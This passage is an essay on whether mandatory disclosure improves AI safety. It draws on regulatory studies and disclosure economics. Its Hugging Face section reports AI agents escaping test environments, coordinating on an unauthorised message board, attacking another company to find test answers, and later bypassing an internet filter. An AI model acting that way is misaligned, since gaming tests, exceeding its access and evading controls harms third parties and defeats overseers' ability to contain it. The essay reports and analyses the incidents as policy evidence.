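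Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the press releases that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began issuing in 2009 about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Employers fined slightly more than the cutoff are probably much like those fined slightly less, except that only the first group gets press releases. Johnson therefore compared other workplaces in the same industry near each group. Those near an employer named in a press release complied better and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance as one press release.

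This study probably has the strongest design of the group, because the cutoff makes the comparison close to random. But it measures the effect of publicity about cases near the cutoff, in a system where inspectors can enter workplaces and impose fines. A nearby employer who reads about a competitor's penalty learns both that OSHA is active in the area and that bad publicity is possible. The result therefore doesn't show that press releases could replace the inspections they report on.

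### Surgeons' report cards and factories' own figures

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those two states with similar patients elsewhere. It included everyone at risk of needing surgery, because a study of only those who had the operation would miss patients whom surgeons turned away.

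Surgeons and hospitals had become more selective about patients. A surgeon can usually see signs of risk that the adjustment formula leaves out, so declining a difficult case protects the surgeon's published death rate. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. The study covers only two states and the first few years, so it doesn't show whether better risk adjustment later solved the problem.

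The problem with America's Toxics Release Inventory was inaccurate reporting. Factories report their own releases of toxic chemicals, often using estimates. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these reports with readings from government air monitors and found that air quality did not always improve when factories reported large reductions.

They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many natural datasets the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

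log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. The monitor readings roughly followed it, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not. Neither test is proof of dishonesty. A monitor picks up pollution from other sources, and someone who estimates emissions and rounds the answer can produce odd digits quite innocently. Still, anyone who judged the policy by the reported totals alone would have overstated its success.

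### What the successes have in common, and whether AI fits

Disclosure works better when the measure is simple and comparable. Los Angeles diners saw a single letter grade that meant the same thing at every restaurant, and water customers could see whether their utility had broken a legal limit. Surgical results were harder to compare, even for much the same operation, because patients differed so much. AI models are harder still to compare, since one company may use a model to summarise documents while another lets it run code. As CDT has pointed out, developers also use different methods to test for the same risk. A single safety grade for a model would probably hide more than it revealed. Narrower measures, such as the share of attacks that succeed against an agent reading email, look more promising, provided someone runs the same attacks on every model.

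The measuring should preferably be done by an outsider. Los Angeles relied on about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, and OSHA's press releases reported what its own inspectors had found. Factories that estimated their own emissions had much more room for error. But outside inspection doesn't guarantee accurate results, as the spike at 90 suggests. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work by Ho on New York, where inspectors differed so much that the grades became unreliable.

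AI has a few outside testers, but developers mostly decide whether to let them in and for how long. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. The number of inspections is much less of a problem than it was for Los Angeles, because only a handful of companies release frontier models. AI lacks an inspector who can insist on access, has enough time and knows what to look for. Graham notes that financial reporting gradually acquired accountants, auditors and rating agencies with an interest in keeping it going, and AI testing firms could come to play a similar role.

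Information also has more effect when people see it as they are deciding. When Yelp, the restaurant review site, showed San Francisco's hygiene scores, people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert were less likely to get a second. Timing can matter just as much. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* reports a study of North Carolina in which warnings about less severe water violations raised bottled-water sales by 40% if they arrived within a day, but had no effect if they came later.

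For AI, this condition holds for some audiences. A bank choosing a model can ask for test results before it signs a contract, and the mine study suggests that investors would notice safety information in the financial reports they already read. Someone opening a chatbot at home sees nothing like the card in a restaurant window, though an app could easily display one if there were a measure worth displaying. The people most exposed to a severe accident might not be customers of any AI company, so they would have no moment of choice. Disclosure might still help them, since water utilities improved without the threat of losing customers, but those customers received the report and knew whom to blame.

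The hardest condition for AI to meet is that harm must happen often enough to be counted. Inspectors frequently find hygiene and mining violations, so a company can see whether it is improving and outsiders can check whether the rule works. Some AI failures are similarly common. Companies could count successful attacks on their agents, dangerous answers that get past a safeguard, or actions users never authorised. Disclosing these could work much as it did for mines.

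Severe AI risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, have no such record. Suppose, as in the invented example earlier, that ten developers each have a 4% chance of a serious incident every year. Over ten years they would have four incidents on average, or two if disclosure halved the risk. But even if disclosure did nothing, there would be about a 24% chance of two or fewer. A decade of data could easily fail to show whether the policy had worked, and the public should not want to wait for more incidents to find out.

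Instead of reporting only actual harm, companies could publish warning signs, such as dangerous capabilities, near misses and safeguards that fail in testing. Mining regulators similarly cite companies for hazards before anyone is killed. But a warning sign is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm it is meant to predict. In Los Angeles, restaurant hygiene scores rose and customers rewarded the better restaurants, yet after twenty years researchers still couldn't show that fewer people were falling ill, even with thousands of recorded infections to study. For the most severe AI risks, researchers have no recorded cases to check test scores against.

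## What happened when AI results and incidents were made public

The closest AI parallel to the restaurant and mining studies is a pair of audits of software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found such products far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the products to see whether the companies had improved them after the publicity.

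### The Gender Shades audit

Some widely used collections of test photographs were 77% male, and in some only about 5% of the people had darker skin, so a product could score well on them and still fail badly on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliament, in which 45% of the faces were female and 46% were darker-skinned. In May 2017 they used it to test products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They didn't need the companies' cooperation because they used the products as any software developer could.

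On 19 December 2017, the researchers sent the three companies a copy of the paper with the company names removed, giving them time to respond before publication. Security researchers often do the same when they find a software flaw. The New York Times reported the study on 9 February 2018 and linked to a version that named the companies.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

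| Product | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, so their gaps equal their error rates for darker-skinned women.

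The table does not prove that naming companies works. It has no 2017 measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so it cannot support the difference-in-differences comparison that the restaurant and mining studies relied on. Face analysis was also improving across the industry, so the named companies would probably have made some progress without being named.

The numbers weaken that explanation. IBM improved the least of the three named companies, by 17.7 points. For Amazon to have improved as much, its product would have had to misclassify about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, roughly the error rate of random guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, higher than any of the named products. So the two extra companies, and Amazon in particular, probably didn't keep pace. This still doesn't show that naming made the difference, because with only five companies, other differences could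 explain the result, such as how seriously managers took the problem.

It is also unclear whether the companies responded to pressure or just to information. Perhaps IBM didn't know about the fault and would have fixed it after a private email. IBM had an updated product ready when Buolamwini presented the paper in February 2018, so it must have started work before most people had heard of the study. But IBM also knew that publication was coming. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, since none of them would want to be the last to improve.

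The fix also gave each company a better product to sell, since the overall error rates of the three products fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Many of the safeguards under debate are less attractive to companies. Training a chatbot to refuse more requests, for example, can drive customers away.

The follow-up also shows why it matters who runs the second test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the audit, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only results in which its software was at least 99% confident, which presumably excluded many of the mistakes. Someone relying on IBM's announcement would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

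Even the independent figures cover only one task. The original paper contained enough information for a company to recreate the test and tune its product to it. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM's attempt to collect more varied training data caused a new problem because it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to this.

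The audit may have had its largest effects through politics. Shareholders, civil rights groups and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters about facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until Congress passed a law. Those decisions came more than two years after the audit, during nationwide protests over racial justice. The protests seem the more likely trigger, though the audit gave people who wanted restrictions figures to cite.

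### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the rules let chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that the document ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which behaviour to accept when training the chatbots.

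Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*, the company said it had removed the portions allowing such conversations with children after Reuters raised concerns. So Meta, like IBM, acted because it expected publication, before most of the public knew about the problem.

The evidence for cause and effect is unusually good here. Meta itself linked the change to the reporter's questions, and no new law or accident could explain the timing. Meta later called the passage an error, but its own checks had not caught it. Senator Edward Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* cites Reuters' finding that the company's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

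But deleting a few sentences required almost no sacrifice from Meta. Markey wanted the company to keep minors off its chatbots, which would have lost it users. He had asked for this before the story and had to ask again after it. A new rule also doesn't guarantee that the chatbots will behave differently. To know whether children were any safer, outsiders would have to test the chatbots or see evidence of how Meta had retrained them.

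The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley responded by telling Meta to preserve its records and give documents to Congress (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). He complained that the company had retracted the rules only after they became public. That criticism is fair, and it also supports the argument for disclosure. A company that had to publish its chatbot rules would probably think harder before approving a sentence like the one about children.

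### Grades for whole companies

Gender Shades and the Reuters story each identified something specific for a company to fix. The effects of publications that grade companies as a whole are harder to identify. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade how safely they behave. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read evidence on nine companies and graded them from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute averaged the grades.

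Seven of the eight companies graded in both the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* and a later edition scored lower in the later one. Their average fell from 1.56 to 1.39, on a scale where a D is worth 1 and a C is worth 2. Anthropic came first in the later edition with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lower scores aren't strong evidence that companies became less safe, because the institute had added two indicators, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents, and a new expert had joined the panel. Scores might also have fallen further without the Index. But the results don't show regular grading producing steady improvement.

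In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says the Index is influencing discussions inside companies. He points out that more than half of them answered the institute's survey, though there was little interest at first. He doesn't name a practice that any company changed. Participation hasn't grown lately either. Five companies answered for each of the last two editions, as Meta started answering and xAI stopped. xAI fell from fourth in the December edition to seventh in the July edition, when it didn't answer the survey.

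A few months earlier, Tegmark had given a more specific example of improvement, Google's openness about its whistleblower policy (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Yet the 2026 Index lists only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published such a policy. According to the Index, Google DeepMind and Meta shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. A company that answers a survey more fully discloses more, but it may not have changed what happens to an employee who reports a problem.

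Anthropic's whistleblower policy is a better candidate. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) recommended that Anthropic publish its full policy, as OpenAI had. By that autumn, Anthropic had told the institute that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published a policy in December. This order of events is consistent with the recommendation having had an effect, and the recommendation was specific enough to act on.

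Others were asking for the same thing, however. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports insiders at AI companies, launched a campaign with more than 35 signatories. That September, California passed SB 53, a transparency law that extends legal protection to whistleblowers at frontier developers, and Anthropic had supported the bill. The Index may have worked partly through the AIWI campaign. The campaign's appeal, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, cites the Index's finding that several companies had no public policy. Community groups used the mortgage data in much the same way.

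According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy Anthropic published covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were still private. Anthropic did commit to monitoring and reviewing how its whistleblowing system works, which AIWI considers a first among frontier companies. AIWI also believes Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal.

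OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, in different circumstances. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a public row that summer over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI had also made departing employees agree not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The Information reports that OpenAI removed this policy after it became public in May 2024. Exposing this one contract term changed how the company treated its staff, and no one can show that the Index has had a comparable effect. Pressure can also provoke resistance. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

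However, the 2026 panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped some of their most important pledges, which were to pause development if their models came close to specified danger levels. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade for its safety framework still rose from C+ in December to B- in July, because the reviewers also judged the framework the most detailed in the industry. The grade alone therefore gave the company little reason to regret the change.

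Only Meta's score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32. Meta had published a fuller safety framework, but so had several other companies. The institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, and it mentions a change of leadership at Meta. The deadlines and the leadership change each seem at least as likely a cause as the wish for a better grade.

Assessing companies for the Index is harder than the testing in Gender Shades, because Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the products themselves, whereas the institute relies mainly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies can also dismiss the judges. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel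 members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

Tegmark attributes the low grades to competition, which he says pushes companies to release products before making them safe. He told Kulp that he would like an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, whose approval companies would need before selling a model. He seems to think that no audience for the Index can punish a company as much as its competitors can.

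### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents combined a serious incident with a great deal of publicity, which makes it the hardest of the four cases to interpret. The main events were as follows:

- **11–13 July:** The agents attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face makes the break-in public.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them.
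- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) announces this publicly, and says it is working with Hugging Face on the response.
- **29 July:** By this date Hugging Face has published a fuller account. OpenAI announces that METR and Redwood Research, an independent AI safety group, will assess how the agents behaved.
- **18 August:** OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, stays on hold until 28 August.
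- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood publish a 91-page analysis.
- **September:** Senator Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in.
- **30 September:** An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirms an investigation of several AI companies.

Estimating the effect of publicity means asking what OpenAI would have done if nobody else had discovered the break-in. It would probably still have contained the agents and repaired its own defences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models had also compromised parts of the company's internal research systems, which no AI company would want to leave exposed. OpenAI could also have paused training privately, since an executive who learned that a swarm of agents had escaped from a test might well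 want to stop training similar models until somebody understood why.

Events before July give some reason to doubt this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI did too little about the problem while it was private, but had paused training and commissioned an outside review within about a month of the public announcement.

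That comparison is less convincing because publicity was not the only thing that changed. The July attack was also much worse than the earlier warnings, and it hit another company. OpenAI had overlooked some of those warnings, so it could not have responded to them. The comparison suggests that publicity had some effect, but it doesn't show how much.

It isn't clear that OpenAI needed the public notice to identify its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI might therefore have found out even if Hugging Face had told nobody. But by the time it did, Hugging Face had announced that it had been attacked,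 so OpenAI could hardly keep quiet. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing its role within a day, though it would have looked far worse if Hugging Face had revealed that role first.

The outside review is easier to attribute to publicity, because a company would have little reason to commission a public analysis of a secret incident. The review also improved on the first accounts. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass the test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to figure out how the test was scored. It also reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat would need to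 know this, because cutting off access to test answers would not stop agents from coordinating.

However, OpenAI set the terms of the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7–13 July. This period covers the attack but leaves out most of the weeks in which OpenAI missed the warning signs. For those weeks, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account. The account is fairly candid, since much of the criticism of OpenAI is based on it, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete.

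Hawley's inquiry concerns the break-in itself and began after the August reports, so it is almost certainly a response to public information. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) reports that the FTC investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, although an official confirmed the investigation only afterward. OpenAI's disclosure therefore can't have started it, but may have given investigators more to ask about.

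In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, and by November the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* was describing OpenAI's new evaluators as "somewhat embedded". The July incident probably made Altman's promise easier to obtain, but the most direct prompt was a rival's public commitment, the "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for. It is too early to say what the evaluators will be able to see or whether OpenAI will act on their findings.

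None of this had solved the underlying problem by September. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, reported the incident within five days and paused much of its other work with its most capable models. It responded much faster than it had to the warning signs in May. By then it had been through a serious breach, two published investigations and a Senate inquiry, any of which could have made it more careful.

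## Why a company may gain by staying silent

IBM, Microsoft and Meta fixed problems after outsiders had exposed them or were about to. According to a well-known result in economics called unraveling, outsiders should rarely need to expose problems, because buyers take silence as bad news and so all but the worst firms disclose voluntarily. If the AI market worked this way, a law requiring disclosure would add very little to a law against lying.

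*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the idea with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and cannot lie about it. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again, so the small number of frontier developers does not by itself undermine the result.

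### How silence unravels

Suppose five AI developers sell models whose safety is worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five figures but not which developer has which, and they pay each silent developer the average figure for the silent group.

| Developers still silent | What buyers pay a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing |
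|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

The last developer stays silent, but buyers now know its value. Real companies would not need to go through these rounds, since their managers could work out where the process ends.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant. Milgrom acknowledges that this assumes the buyer can check both the facts the salesman reports and his claim to have reported everything he knows.

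The result also holds only if disclosure is cheap, buyers notice when it is missing, and buyers agree on what counts as better. The last assumption may not hold for AI, because some customers prefer a model that refuses less. The same five developers are an example of what happens when the other assumptions fail.

### When disclosure is costly

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure. Suppose it is 25. The developer worth 100 still discloses and keeps 75. Buyers then pay 50 for a developer that stays silent, so the developer worth 80 discloses as well and keeps 55. The remaining three are worth 40 on average, so buyers pay 40 for each. The developer worth 60 would keep only 35 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, as do the developers worth 20 and 40.

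The outcome depends on buyers' expectations as well as the cost of disclosure. If buyers had assumed that only the developers worth 20 and 40 would stay silent, they would have paid a silent developer 30. The developer worth 60 would then have disclosed, because it would have kept 35 after paying the cost. Both outcomes are stable, so a more suspicious public can lead the same companies to disclose more.

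*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's work as showing that when disclosure costs more, a company needs better news before it will disclose. If all developers are silent at first, the developer worth 60 would disclose at a cost below 20, and the one worth 40 would disclose at a cost below 10. A company will disclose worse news when its information is more precise, because withholding precise information does it more damage. This is discouraging for AI, where a test score may be a poor guide to the chance of real harm, because buyers won't punish a company much for withholding a number they wouldn't have trusted.

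An AI developer may stay silent partly to protect trade secrets. A full account of how it trained a model to resist attacks could help a competitor do the same. The harm from disclosure may fall with time, as Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper, and this could explain why some companies report late rather than never. A late report might still be useful to researchers, but it would be much less useful to a customer choosing between models, because developers replace their models so quickly.

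Disclosure can also hurt profits without giving away any secrets. The Duke University economist Hotz describes markets where better-informed customers become more sensitive to price, which intensifies price competition. Under some patterns of customer preferences, even a company with a high-quality product then prefers to stay silent, whether or not disclosure is free. Two AI developers with equally secure models might prefer that business customers not find this out, because customers who knew would have one less reason to pay extra for either model.

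Grossman suggests that a seller can reveal quality without publishing the details by offering a warranty against a failure that everybody can observe. For example, a developer could promise to compensate a customer whenever an attacker takes control of its agent. Buyers would then distrust a competitor that refused to make the same promise. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of failure depends only on the seller's quality. A customer who gives an agent access to every company password makes a costly failure more likely, so a developer with a secure product might still have good reason to limit the warranty.

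Unlike other costs of disclosure, lawsuits mostly deter companies with bad news. If a developer publishes a test showing that its model helps people commit fraud, a victim's lawyer can use it to argue that the company knew. Suppose this legal risk affects only the developers worth 20 and 40. If both stay silent, buyers will pay each of them the average, 30, so the developer worth 40 will stay silent if disclosure would add more than 10 to its expected legal costs. Legal risk can therefore keep the most important results private even when it affects only some companies.

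*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a 22-person workshop on AI risk asked what would protect a developer, an evaluator or a government body that disclosed a risk before anyone had a way to reduce it. Jackson and colleagues write that without protection, these organisations may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone else understand the risk.

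The workshop participants also discussed the risk that published details help attackers, which is why companies already report some details privately. A company with poor safeguards can use this risk as a respectable excuse for staying silent. If careful developers also decline to publish for security reasons, buyers can't treat silence as proof of a bad result.

The participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public gets general findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. Some thought that the structure of a risk, such as the steps in an attack, may often be more useful to outsiders than exact numbers, and less sensitive. If so, security is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting past a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that testers got past it.

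### When buyers miss the silence

Suppose now that disclosure is free again, but half of the buyers don't notice when a report is missing. They assume that a silent developer is average and pay 60. The other half reason as before. With 20 and 40 silent, the attentive buyers pay 30, so silence is worth

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45.

The developer worth 40 gains 5 by staying silent, and the developer worth 20 gains 25. The developer worth 60 still discloses. In this example, the developer worth 40 gains from silence only if more than a third of buyers are inattentive, and the developer worth 60 gains nothing from it unless all buyers are inattentive.

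*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The withholding seemed deliberate, since senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and the more they expected to benefit from silence, the more they withheld.

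A laboratory game differs greatly from a bank buying AI software, because a professional buyer can send every developer the same questions and see which ones go unanswered. But the finding about feedback is worrying for AI, because customers rarely learn what a silent company would have told them. If an AI provider never tested for a rare and severe failure, a customer might see no sign of it for years, whereas someone who eats at a dirty restaurant may be ill by the next day.

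A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One way is to list the results each company has not published, as some AI indexes already do. This would make the missing results visible to people who would never look for them. It wouldn't show whether a gap was due to a bad result, a trade secret or a test the company never ran.

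Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's facts, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has 50 test results and its customers will read only five. The developer reports the best five. A sensible customer assumes that the other 45 are no better than the worst of those, but can't tell whether they are slightly worse or terrible. The selection could easily fool a customer who takes the five as typical.

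### When nobody knows which tests a company has run

Silence is suspicious only if the company has something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price without helping a competitor. He answered that shareholders can't be sure the managers have the information.

Suppose that each of the five developers has tested its model with probability one half, and that a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. Disclosure is free and all buyers are attentive. The silent group now includes every untested developer, which makes up half of the total and is worth 60 on average. It also includes developers that tested and found 20 or 40, which make up another fifth and are worth 30 on average. Silence is therefore worth

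(0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 30) / (0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 51.4.

A developer that tests its model and finds it is worth 60, 80 or 100 discloses the result, while one that finds 20 or 40 stays silent. Buyers can't tell the silent developer from those that haven't tested, so it does better than it would by disclosing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes such firms as riding on the coattails of those that don't know their own risk. The untested developers lose out, because buyers value their models at 51.4 when they are worth 60 on average.

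Silence protects fewer developers as testing becomes more common. Once buyers believe that more than five in six developers have tested, silence is worth less than 40, so the developer worth 40 discloses. But small obstacles to disclosure can combine to keep more developers silent. If half the developers have tested and disclosure also costs 10, the developer worth 60 stays silent too. If all of them had tested, disclosure would have to cost about 20 to have that effect.

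Most people following AI know that frontier developers test for some dangers before releasing a model, so complete silence about those would look odd. Silence is a more serious problem for tests that nobody has reason to expect. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, but customers could hardly have asked about it before July. A developer might also run an unusual experiment on how its model manipulates people, dislike the result, and never mention it, and outsiders would not know that a report was missing.

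A developer that has no results would like to prove it, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a private auditor could confirm this. A government is better able to check because it can make people testify under oath and demand documents. This is one advantage of a disclosure law that customers can't get by paying closer attention.

### Whether forced disclosure leads to less testing

The main objection to requiring companies to publish whatever they find is that they can avoid bad news by not looking for it.

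The five-developer example shows how this could happen. Take a developer that has not yet tested and is equally likely to be worth any of the five figures. If disclosure is voluntary, a bad result costs it little, because it can stay silent and receive 51.4. On average, a developer that tests receives

(51.4 + 51.4 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 5 ≈ 68.6,

and one that doesn't test receives 51.4. Testing is worthwhile if it costs less than about 17.

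Now suppose that the law requires disclosure and that companies obey it. Buyers know that a silent developer has not tested and is not hiding a bad result, so they pay it 60. A developer that tests has to publish the result, even a bad one it would otherwise have hidden, and receives 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, which is also 60 on average. Testing no longer raises its expected income, so even a cheap test would lose it money.

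Polinsky and Shavell find the same pattern in a more general model. Their firms still have some reason to test under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price, but less reason than under voluntary disclosure. If demand is linear, the information is worth only half as much to the firm as to society, so some worthwhile tests don't happen. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) find a more extreme version, in which a seller tests and discloses unless disclosure is mandatory. When testing costs nothing and disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something, so the seller has to test and publish the results to prove otherwise. A mandatory rule removes that suspicion, so the seller no longer needs to test.

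However, Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers the bad news and stops them from being too suspicious of untested products, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and therefore more good news. They could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better.

The model may also be a poor guide to AI safety in some respects. In it, a company can test how risky its product is but can't then repair it. An AI developer often can, by retraining the system or restricting who uses it. This makes the objection stronger, because a test that a company skips could have led to a private fix. On the other hand, voluntary disclosure is beneficial in the model because good news leads more people to buy safe products. For an AI system that might help someone build a weapon, the public probably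 cares more about hearing the bad news.

The effect may also be smaller than the example suggests. Frontier developers test partly to make their products work and to avoid accidents that would hurt them too, and a disclosure rule doesn't remove these benefits. Managers also often have some idea of what a test will find. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms differ in what they expect, buyers will infer that a firm that doesn't test is riskier than average. In the example, buyers would pay an untested developer less than 60, which would restore some of the reason to test.

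The tests a disclosure law is most likely to discourage are probably those that have little commercial value and could badly embarrass the company. A company needs to know whether its coding agent deletes customers' files, but it could sell the same agent without finding out how much the model would help a terrorist. Estimating how much testing such a law would prevent requires empirical evidence, which these economic models don't provide.

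### A duty to test

The government could require companies to investigate what they would otherwise choose not to. Polinsky and Shavell agree that forced disclosure would be desirable if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate. But regulators know too little about products to do this, as some American safety rules show. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must run a 30-minute test of whether a mattress resists a flame, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

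The same problem would be worse in AI. If a regulator requires a test for known kinds of cyberattack, the developer can run that test and investigate nothing else. The regulator would also have to keep updating the required tests as evaluation methods changed. A broader duty to investigate severe risks by suitable methods would need updating less often, but it would let a company choose a test it expected to pass.

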